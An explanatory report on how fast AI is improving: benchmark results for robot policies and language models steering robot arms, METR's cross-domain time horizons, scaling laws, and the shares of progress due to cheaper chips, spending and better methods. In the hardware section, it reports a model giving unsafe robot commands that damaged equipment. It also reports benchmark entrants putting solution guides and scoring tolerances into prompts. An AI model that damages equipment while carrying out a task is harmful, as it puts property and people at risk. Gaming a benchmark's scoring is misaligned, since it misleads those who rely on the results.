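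Yang and colleagues assume that a reference panel of seven openly available policies performs, on average, as well on every benchmark as the policies' general capability predicts. Choosing a different panel would shift every policy's estimated capability by the same amount, so the ranking and the growth rate would not change. However, it would change how much harder one benchmark appears than another. The estimate that RoboDojo's median task is about 1,200 times as difficult as LIBERO's is therefore less certain than the doubling time of 8.5 months.

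Simulated scores also depend on test conditions. Randomising the scene made all 69 tasks harder, and on RoboTwin the typical effect would cut a score of 50% to 8%. Scores can differ even on nominally identical tests. On one group of SimplerEnv tasks, a policy from Nvidia scored 54% in the team's own run, 62% in another group's and 68% in Nvidia's report. That 14-point spread is more than half the average policy's yearly gain on a task it completes half the time.

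### Language models without robot training

Three of the 44 entries are general-purpose language models. For *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues connected these models to RoboDojo's simulated arms. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and the current position of both grippers, and replies with a new target position for one or both. Ordinary software calculates the joint movements, and the model then receives the result. The model has up to 100 turns per attempt.

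OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged a 22.5% success rate across RoboDojo's five task categories. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard that September scored 19.3%. GPT-5.5, released five months before Astra, scored 0.9% with the same connection to the robot, so the software around the model cannot explain Astra's higher score. On the scale that links the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 ranks 39th and GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth.

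Astra's strengths are very different from those of trained policies. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at arranging digits into the largest possible number, compared with 5% for the best trained policy. It failed every attempt to insert tubes into a rack, while one trained policy succeeded 59% of the time. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for a trained policy. In one mahjong task it picked out the correct tile but never completed the move, while the best trained policy succeeded 90% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because only they received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

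By November, Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, against 42% for WALL-OSS-1.0-lite. Both are mean scores that give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the robots fully completed a smaller share of the tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company ran the test itself at the model's highest effort setting, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran Astra at medium effort. Yang and colleagues left the result out of their trend because Anthropic had not published scores for individual tasks.

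Such entries also call for caution because some entrants put solution guides for particular tasks into the prompt, or told the model how much error the scoring program would tolerate. In mid-November RoboDojo's organisers published rules for language models and stopped ranking entries that broke them.

Results vary even more between benchmarks. On RoboMME, a set of simulated tasks that test memory, such as counting events or remembering where an object went, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts, according to *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). The best trained policy on the RoboMME leaderboard scored 60.8%, and people scored 90.5%, though they controlled the robot through a different interface. The same model can look close to human or very unreliable, depending on whether the tasks mainly require memory or precise movement.

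### Nine models on real arms

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models by giving them control of a real two-armed robot. The six tasks were stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model made 20 attempts at every task, and some models repeated the whole test at other settings.

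An attempt ended after 40 actions, and models earned partial credit for each stage they reached. Putting one of three objects in the safe earned 25%, and storing all three and closing the lid earned 100%. Models kept credit for progress they later undid. GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video, although it was also one of the nine models tested.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best mean score, 48.4%, a negligible 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the points in these scores came from partial progress. The five strongest models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but the other tasks were completed much less often. In 180 attempts at the bottle task, the models stood a single bottle upright six times and never managed two.

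The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so a model had to pinch the thin side wall. The gripper's sensor then gave almost the same reading as when it had closed on nothing. Stronger models checked the grasp by lifting the bowl a little, while weaker ones often treated it as a miss, let go and tried again. Two of the weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in about 60% of their grasps, compared with 32–39% for three of the stronger ones.

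Leet and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of record-setting models' scores against their release dates. Scores doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with an interval from 36.1 to 59.5 days. This can't continue for long, because one more doubling would take the best score from 48.4% to 96.8%, and a second would take it past 100%.

Growth should slow well before scores reach the ceiling. Doubling the score from 24.2% to 48.4% means raising the odds about threefold, from 0.32 to 0.94. Doubling it again to 96.8% means raising them 32-fold, to 30. If the odds kept improving at a steady rate, the second doubling would take more than three times as long as the first. The 53.9-day figure is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, although it fairly summarizes four months in which scores were low.

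The 40-action limit also affects the figure. Most models kept making progress until they ran out of actions or made an error they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table, so their scores mainly measure how much they can do in 40 actions. A higher limit would almost certainly raise all the scores, but the robot would take longer.

Speed and cost also improved, though not in the same models. Between July and September, the fastest rate rose from 12 completed stages an hour to 54, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 a stage to $0.38. The fastest set-up, GPT-6 Astra with premium service, cost $4.51 a stage, while the cheapest took over four minutes a stage. Gemini 4 Argon was the slowest, at seven stages an hour. It sometimes took so long to choose its next move that an arm overheated while holding its position.

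### Time limits, cost and the freedom to write code

Results on real robot arms look much better in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembling parts, turning dice to a chosen number and throwing an object at a target. It had up to two hours per attempt and a camera that measures distance, and it could write and run its own programs while it worked.

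The model used this freedom to calculate positions that it would otherwise have had to estimate by eye. If a part did not fit, it could take a closer picture, write a new calculation and try another angle. In ASPIRE, the system used for comparison, the same model writes and refines a program beforehand, and the robot then runs it unchanged. On an assembly task with four pairs of parts, the fixed program failed all ten attempts, while the model that could revise its code during the task succeeded in eight.

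Assembling the four pairs took 37 minutes and $17 in model fees on average, and folding a towel one end at a time took 51 minutes and $24. The Berkeley robot folded a towel in half that time in 2010, although nobody had programmed Astra specifically for towels. In one 49-minute run, planning and reasoning took up 68% of the time, and the arm moved for less than a quarter of it.

A version that let the model submit several actions at once cut the assembly time to under eight minutes and the cost to $4. It succeeded in all five attempts, but the study had few trials. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

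Models did far worse a few months earlier with less help. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models steer a simulated arm one movement command at a time. On LIBERO, the easiest of the four benchmarks above, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. The team then added a small cursor that a model could move over the camera image to find out what was under it and how far away that was. On a ten-task subset, this raised the best model's success rate from 6% to 32%.

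| Study | Robot | What the model controls | Limit per attempt | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues, July 2026 | Simulated | Gripper movements | Not comparable | 5.5% of tasks completed |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | Simulated | Gripper targets | 100 turns | 22.5% of tasks completed |
| Jia and colleagues, September 2026 | Real | Gripper or joint targets, and its own programs | 120 minutes | At least 80% in seven of eight set-ups |
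| Leet and colleagues, October 2026 | Real | Gripper targets | 40 actions | 48.4% with partial credit |

The results in the table do not form a trend, because the tasks, models and tools all changed from one study to the next. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the tools by giving one language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same 40 simulated tasks through four different control systems. Its success rate ranged from 20% to 45%. Two trained robot policies scored 31% and 42%, so whether the language model beat them depended on the control system. In a test that removed a ready-made grasping tool, one system's success rate fell from 45% to 17.5% and the best system's fell from 50% to 37.5%.

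Tests in simulators can also hide how slow a model is. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models generated responses. The pause makes little difference to success with a fixed arm and a stationary bowl. But a legged robot that has to keep its balance needs about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every few seconds. Faster responses would help, as would having a trained policy handle the rapid movements while the language model gives it instructions.

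### From simulation to hardware

The ASPIRE programs show how large the gap between simulated and real tests can be. They built a block pyramid in all 25 attempts in simulation but in only one in ten attempts on the real robot, even though the researchers had refined the programs on the real robot before the test. Cameras shift slightly, arms sag, and objects slip in ways that a simulator may not reproduce.

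Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real robots but stopped after it repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. Only one of the 33 attempts they kept fully succeeded. These attempts are too few and too selective to give a reliable success rate, and the set-up clearly mattered. Astra stacked bowls in one of four attempts, compared with at least 70% in the tests by Leet and colleagues, who used different arms and software that limited how far the arms could move in one action.

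Real tests sometimes produce higher scores than simulated ones, however. RoboDojo has a separate set of 18 tasks for real robots, which three trained policies had completed by September. They succeeded in 24%, 13% and 7% of attempts, compared with 12%, 7% and 1% on the simulated benchmark. The two sets of tasks differ, so the higher scores don't mean that the real tasks are easier. The policies ranked in the same order on both, which is weak evidence that rankings from simulation hold for real robots, but three policies are too few to establish that scores improve at the same rate on both.

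## Can these rates be put on one scale?

Progress in storage and processing is measured in bytes and calculations per dollar. Progress in language models is measured in index points or time horizons (the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time), and progress in robot policies is measured in Elo points. Determining which is improving fastest requires a unit that applies to all of them. The candidates are human working time, the odds of success, the cost of reaching a fixed performance, and economic value.

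### Four candidate scales

| Scale | Main assumption | Storage and processing | Language understanding | Robot control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Tasks that take people longer are harder for machines | No | Yes, mostly reasoning and software | Driving, roughly |
| Odds of success | Doubling the odds means the same on every test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of a fixed performance | Some machine already reaches that performance | Yes | Yes | Only tasks robots can already do |
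| Economic value | Prices reflect what a machine can do | Yes | In part | In part |

Human working time is a suitable measure for software, where a long job tends to have many steps that can each go wrong, but it makes little sense for chips. An AI chip does over a quadrillion calculations a second. If a person needed a minute for each, one second of the chip's work would take about two billion years. But METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. By that rule, the chip is doing many one-minute tasks, and doubling its speed would not change its time horizon.

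Odds of success can be calculated for any task that a machine can pass or fail, including language and robot tasks. But doubling the odds can take more progress on one test than on another, so which field improves faster depends on the benchmark. Robot policies multiply their odds by about 2.7 a year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best language models multiply theirs by 1.7 a year on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On one with a slope of 2, where the questions are closer together in difficulty, the same progress multiplies the odds by e^1.1, or 3. Yang and colleagues tested separate slopes for their four robot benchmarks and found that they barely changed the predictions. Odds are therefore a fairly consistent unit within simulated manipulation, but that test included no language benchmarks.

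Cost comes closest to covering everything. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices with benchmark results from April 2024 to late 2025 to find how fast the price of a given score fell. For the models that offered the best scores for the money, it fell five- to tenfold a year on science questions and contest mathematics. A dollar therefore bought twice as many answers of the same quality every 3.6 to 5.2 months, while it takes about 20 months to buy twice as much chip performance. This is the fairest comparison of language with processing, since both figures hold quality fixed and measure what a dollar buys. (They are not independent, because cheaper chips are one reason the answers got cheaper.)

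The rate is not very reliable. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Gundlach and colleagues had so little data on software engineering that the result is compatible with no progress. The cost of running a whole benchmark also stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length.

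Falling cost can measure progress only once some machine can do the job. No robot at any price can yet assemble whatever flat-pack furniture a customer brings home, so the first one that can will have no earlier price to compare against. Even for jobs that robots already do, long price records are scarce. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. Forethought had no trustworthy data on how far robot prices fall as production grows.

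Economic value is the easiest scale to apply, but it is also the easiest to misread. In the second quarter of 2026, the memory industry's revenue rose by more than half while the number of bits shipped grew only modestly. A scale based on sales would therefore count price increases during a shortage as a large advance in storage. Value also doesn't rise steadily with ability. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. A robot could improve from 50% to 95% on such a task without becoming worth using, then be worth a full wage after improving by a few more points.

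### From 90% to 99%

Suppose one robot improves from 90% success to 99% in a year, while another goes from 10% to 50%. Which has made more progress?

| Measure | From 90% to 99% | From 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Up 10% | Up fivefold |
| Failures | Down tenfold | Down 1.8-fold |
| Odds of success | Up elevenfold, from 9 to 99 | Up ninefold, from 0.11 to 1 |

The second robot improved much more in success rate, the first improved much more in failure rate, and the two improved almost equally in odds of success. The first robot's doubling time is over seven years for its success rate but three and a half months for its odds of success. The tenfold drop in failures matters more to a warehouse owner who pays someone to fix each one. The extra successes matter more to a prospector whose robot either finds a nugget or finds nothing.

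Rankings of measured results can reverse in the same way. In *RoboTeam* (2026), language models directed teams of simulated robot arms. With GPT-6.1 Sol in charge, every handover in the median relay task failed at least once, but the team completed eight of the nine relay tasks by retrying. In the mosaic tasks most steps worked, but the median task had 162 steps, and the team completed only five of the nine. Relay therefore ranks above mosaic by completed tasks but far below it by failed steps. Failed steps might matter more on real hardware, where a dropped part can break.

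In the trials on real robot arms by Leet and colleagues, the best score doubled every 53.9 days, the fastest rate of work doubled every 45.4 days, and the lowest model fee per completed stage halved every 23.2 days. The rate for speed of work comes from only four record-setting models and the rate for fees from only three, and the fees don't include the cost of the robot.

### Odds in manipulation and dollars in chips

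The odds that a robot policy succeeds at a simulated task double every 8.5 months on average, and the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years. These are doublings of different things, so although the first rate is 2.4 times the second, that doesn't mean manipulation is improving 2.4 times as fast. More data would not change this. The gap between the rates is already too wide to be chance, since the interval for robots runs from about 6 to 12.5 months and Epoch AI's interval for chips runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years.

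Doubling performance per dollar always doubles the number of calculations a dollar buys. The effect of doubling a robot's odds of success depends on its starting success rate. The robot finishes 82% more jobs if it starts at 10%, a third more at 50%, and only about 5% more at 90%. Steady growth in the odds therefore looks like rapid progress that slows down when measured by finished jobs. Measured by failures, progress speeds up, because the same doubling removes 9% of failures at a 10% success rate and nearly half of them at 90%.

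The use of odds is also partly a convention. If Yang and colleagues had defined capability as the square root of the odds, the doubling time would be 17 months, and if they had used the square, it would be just over four months. The ranking of policies and every predicted score would be the same in both cases. The scale for calculations per second is not open to choice in this way, because calculations can be added up.

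Price-performance measures what a fixed sum buys, but the robot scale leaves out cost, so a policy that doubled its odds by using ten times as much computing would get full credit. The chip estimate also covers what customers bought, while the robot estimate covers what researchers ran in a simulator. A fair comparison would set the falling cost of a calculation against the falling cost of, for example, a towel folded with 99% reliability, but there is not yet a long enough record of the second.

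### METR's comparison across fields

The most direct comparison of growth rates is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found that time horizons in software doubled about every seven months. To see whether time horizons grew at a similar rate in other fields, METR used nine benchmarks for which many models had published scores. They covered science questions, contest mathematics, programming, operating a computer through its screen, video and driving.

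Each benchmark needed an estimate of how long its tasks take people, and some of the estimates were informal. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself until he had four solutions at each of five difficulty levels, and got 24 of 28 right. For programming puzzles, he estimated 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on his memory of preparing for job interviews. METR lengthened the times where people often failed. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, people succeeded 72.36% of the time, so METR divided each task's time by 0.7236.

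METR fitted the same S-shaped curve it used for its software tasks, with horizon h and slope β, and added an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

When a benchmark had separate scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR found the h and β that best fitted them. Many benchmarks had only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both h and β. For these, METR set β to 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own software tasks, and searched for the horizon h that reproduced the score.

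If half of a benchmark's tasks take four minutes, half take sixteen, and none can be solved by guessing, a model with a horizon of 16 minutes should succeed at 77% of the short tasks and 50% of the long ones. An overall score of 63% therefore implies a horizon of 16 minutes. A score of 90% implies about two hours, far longer than any task in the benchmark, but it would imply only 38 minutes if the true slope were 1.2 instead of the assumed 0.6. METR had this problem with the programming puzzles, where the real slope was much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut exaggerated the horizons of high-scoring models. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

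In science questions, mathematics and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. In computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so computer use was about two years behind if each doubling took four months. This was partly because models often clicked in the wrong place, as they did in over 75% of a sample of failed attempts at OSWorld.

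The horizon of Tesla's driving system grew much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a different method to measure it. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over, from a website that collects drivers' reports, and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It then converted distance to time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. A car that averages 45 miles between disengagements therefore averages 67.5 minutes between them. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/67.5), which falls to 50% at 67.5 × ln 2, or 47 minutes.

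This makes driving seem out of place in the group, because an hour on the road is closer to sixty one-minute tasks than to one difficult task. Still, the method cannot explain why Tesla's horizon grew so slowly. Doubling that horizon halves the odds of a failure on a trip much shorter than the horizon, which is nearly the same improvement as in software, where doubling a model's horizon divides the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by e^0.6, or 1.8. Yet Tesla's doubling took about five times as long as the four months that METR found for recent software models.

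The data are a bigger worry. Tesla owners may use the system only where they expect it to cope, and if they start using it in harder conditions as it improves, the data will understate its progress. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the figures it needed. The 20-month figure therefore applies only to Tesla's system, and a better estimate for self-driving as a whole might be quite different.

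### Computer use and robots since 2025

METR could not tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate, but computer use has clearly not stagnated. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results for a revised version of OSWorld, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, above the human rate on the original. The benchmark's successor, *OSWorld2.0*, has 108 jobs that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the jobs that need no internet access, at roughly 40 minutes each. This score is not a time horizon because it includes credit for unfinished work, but the best horizons in computer use in 2025 were only minutes long.

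There is very little data on robot manipulation measured in human working time. METR's study describes how it would time people on RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, but reports no growth rate for them. In January 2026 METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, whereas GPT-5, released the same year as Sonnet 4.5, had a software horizon of over two hours. A doubling time can't be calculated from the single coffee measurement. Leet and colleagues did find a trend, but it is in scores rather than human working time.

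Human time may also be the wrong measure for much of what is difficult for robots. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests people and automated methods on tasks that must be done within a short window, such as catching a falling ruler, where the window averages 0.255 seconds. People scored 85.4% overall. Automated methods had trouble completing the tasks when all their computing time was counted, and some used up the window computing what to do. If human time measured difficulty for robots, catching the ruler should be about fourteen doublings easier than an 80-minute programming job.

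### Which tasks get measured

The same weakness appears on the language side with video. On one benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that most of the footage in the long videos was irrelevant, so it ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant footage. That length had almost no effect on accuracy either. A question about a long film may still depend on only two or three moments, and a person can skip to them.

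METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the time a task takes humans multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The rule is sensible, but it limits the comparison to fields where human time helps predict whether models fail. Using money instead of time did not help, since on a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

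Benchmark designers also choose tasks on which they expect progress. They have little use for a test on which every model will score zero for the next ten years, and METR says it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. A collection of benchmarks will therefore tend to contain fields in which models were about to improve. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that METR's nine benchmarks hardly test.

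Automatic scoring adds to the bias because it makes a task both convenient for a benchmark and easier to improve on. If a program can mark an answer, developers can have a model attempt the task thousands of times and train it to repeat what earned a good mark. Robot tasks can be practiced this way in a simulator, where resetting the scene takes almost no effort, but mostly not in a real kitchen.

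METR does not know whether benchmarks exaggerate only ability, by a constant factor, or also its growth. If horizons are 30 times shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks but both double every four months, real tasks stay about 20 months behind. If the two start equal but horizons on real tasks double every eight months instead of four, the gap is 23-fold after three years and keeps widening. Progress in computer use looks more like a fixed delay, but OSWorld is itself an automatically scored benchmark.

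### Level and growth

A machine's current ability is a poor guide to how quickly it is improving. Driving had the slowest growth in METR's study, yet Waymo's cars already crash less often than people on the roads they serve. Computer use had some of the shortest time horizons but was growing as fast as mathematics. Arguments about AI often treat ability as evidence of the rate of progress, or the reverse. A critic may cite a robot fumbling with a cable as evidence of slow progress, or an enthusiast may cite a short doubling time as if the machine were already competent.

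Level and growth together determine when one field overtakes another, provided both keep growing at their present rates. If the field behind has a horizon R times shorter and doubles every d₁ months, while the leader doubles every d₂ months, it catches up after:

months to catch up = log₂ R / (1/d₁ − 1/d₂)

If a field is 50-fold behind and doubles every 4 months while the leader doubles every 20, it catches up in 28 months. If both double every 4 months, it never catches up, but it reaches any given level less than two years after the leader.

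The same arithmetic could estimate when a field will reach human-level performance, if human performance can be measured on the same scale. Crashes per mile and success at folding towels are such scales. Where human performance can't be measured this way, experts have tried to estimate how far the field has come towards human ability. For disks and chips, setting a human level requires estimates of how much a brain stores and how fast it computes.

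## How much of the progress in language came from better hardware?

Cheaper chips explain only part of the five- to tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given benchmark score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues also analyzed open models separately, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can run them. After dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold yearly fall in price to better methods.

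Hardware affects how good a language model is less directly than it affects the cost of running one. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets allow more training compute, and better methods get more out of each operation. Both lower the model's error in predicting text, and a model that predicts text better usually scores higher on tasks.

### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The curve is now usually written as:

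error = E + A × C^(−b)

Researchers model a language model's error as E + A × C^(−b), where C is training compute, E is the error that no model can avoid, and A × C^(−b) is the avoidable error. They fit A and b to experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a b of 0.093 for small models of modern design. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found 0.154 in 2022, using different text and a different way of splitting it into pieces.

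If b is 0.093, a model with ten times the compute still has 10^(−0.093), or 81%, of the avoidable error. Halving the avoidable error takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times the compute. (At 0.154 it takes 90 times.)

Steady gains need exponential growth in compute. If a developer trains one model a year and adds the same amount of compute each time, the second model has twice the compute of the first and 6% less avoidable error. The eleventh has 10% more compute than the tenth, and its avoidable error is less than 1% lower. If the developer instead multiplies compute by five each year, avoidable error falls by 14% each year.

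Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores generally follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases. In the simplest version of that curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same amount. If that amount were three, three tenfold increases would raise a score from 25% to 50%, then 75%, then 90%. The link between compute and benchmark scores is the least certain step in this argument, because the scaling law covers average error and doesn't predict which skills a model will gain.

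### Chips and budgets

Logarithms turn Epoch AI's yearly growth factors (5 for training compute, 3.5 for training costs and 1.49 for chip performance per dollar) into shares. Each cause's share of the growth in compute is its logarithm divided by the total:

cheaper chips: ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 = 25%

higher spending: ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.25 / 1.61 = 78%

Cheaper chips therefore accounted for about a quarter of the growth, and spending accounted for most of the rest. The shares add up to 103% because the figures come from separate estimates over different periods. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips, their share ranges from 19% to 31%. If chips improved by only 32% a year, as older estimates suggest, their share would be 17%.

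Data on whole computer systems give almost the same split. HumanProgress quotes a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, which found that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware costs doubled each year. Higher spending accounts for 76% of that growth, and more performance per dollar accounts for 24%.

Older figures imply that spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in training compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so spending would account for 61% of the growth. Compute per dollar would then have grown 74% a year, faster than any estimate of growth in chip price-performance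 over those years. Developers probably made up the difference by switching to shorter number formats and keeping their chips busier.

The same Epoch AI analysis splits the growth into increases in the number of chips in a training run (1.69-fold a year), the length of the run (1.53-fold) and the speed of each chip (1.41-fold). On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The share for faster chips happens to be close to the share for cheaper chips, but it measures speed regardless of price.

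All these shares divide past progress among different factors. They can't show what would have happened if chips had stopped getting cheaper, because investors might also have put up less money.

### Better methods

A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute counts as tenfold algorithmic progress. Better training data usually counts as algorithmic progress too.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others produced a widely used estimate in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of three each year, with a 95% interval that now runs from 1.5 to 64. They assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill objected that developers with more compute may also have better methods, and that correcting for this could make progress look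 much slower.

Other estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability. On a weighted average, that compute fell 60-fold each year. The figure applies to matching a capability that another model already has, which is easier than reaching it first because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

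Trends of this kind can also be based on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the improvement would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Several sources give figures near threefold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that they measure different things. For example, the threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* is for the cost of running models, while Ho's 2024 study looks at the cost of training them.

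Logarithms can also be used to split the growth in effective compute into shares, including the gain from better methods. In the table, compute is assumed to grow fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold.

| Yearly gain from methods | Growth in effective compute | Cheaper chips | Higher spending | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 17% | 53% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 15% | 45% | 41% |
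| 10-fold | 50-fold | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 7% | 22% | 71% |

Cheaper chips are the smallest of the three causes in every row. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland estimated that methods improved 6.3-fold a year and compute grew 4.5-fold, so methods account for 55% of the total. *From AGI to ASI* estimates tenfold growth in effective compute, which matches the first row.

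Methods also seem to matter a great deal in recent models. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index even though, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute. OpenAI used a smaller model and put more of its effort into the later stages of training. By one estimate, teaching models to reason at length was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on some benchmarks. It also made each answer require more computation, so some of the work moved from training hardware to the hardware that runs the model.

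METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

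### Do better methods need more compute?

Compute and methods may not be separate causes, although the table treats them that way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main improvements since 2012 on small models by removing them one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements raised compute efficiency less than twofold. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, they raised it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

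However, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, because its error fell more steeply as compute increased. The efficiency gain was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the compute of 2023's models and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency 352-fold at that scale. A better balance between model size and amount of training text, worked out by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

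If that is right, much of what looked like a series of new methods was really two changes whose benefits grew with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how the mistake arises. A researcher who keeps comparing new models with the same old method sees the gap widen each year and assumes that someone has invented a better method. In one of the paper's examples, a newer type of transformer gains 63% a year on the LSTM but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so the measured rate of progress is either 63% a year or zero, depending on which older model is the baseline.

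The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ operations to 1.3 × 10²², over 100,000 times as many. A small error in either slope would change the estimate a lot. When Epoch AI discussed an earlier version of the experiments in February 2026, a simple extrapolation to 10²³ operations gave a figure of more than 20,000-fold. The growing advantage of transformers is believable, but its size at the frontier is not well established.

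This makes the shares in the table harder to interpret. With 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, all the new methods together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. Some of the progress credited to methods therefore would not have appeared without more compute. The share credited to cheaper chips should probably be higher than the 10% in the third row, but nobody knows how much higher.

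Better training data also contributed to progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model designs and collections of training text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text gave a 12-fold gain and better designs 3.7-fold. The newest design and text together gave a 15-fold gain over the 2019 pair, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold total expected from multiplying the separate gains.

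Those results may not carry over to large models. A small model has limited capacity, so filtering out poor text helps it more, and many design improvements are meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Most of the collections were also selected from the same web crawl, and there must be a limit to how much better the selection can get.

### Earlier studies and the "bitter lesson"

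The question is older than language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace compared gains from hardware and from better methods in fields that included chess, Go, factoring large numbers, scheduling and planning. Better methods contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, so hardware supplied roughly half to two-thirds of the total. Methods mostly improved in small steps, fairly smoothly over the years.

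Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field, and that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power, much as the scaling law implies for language.

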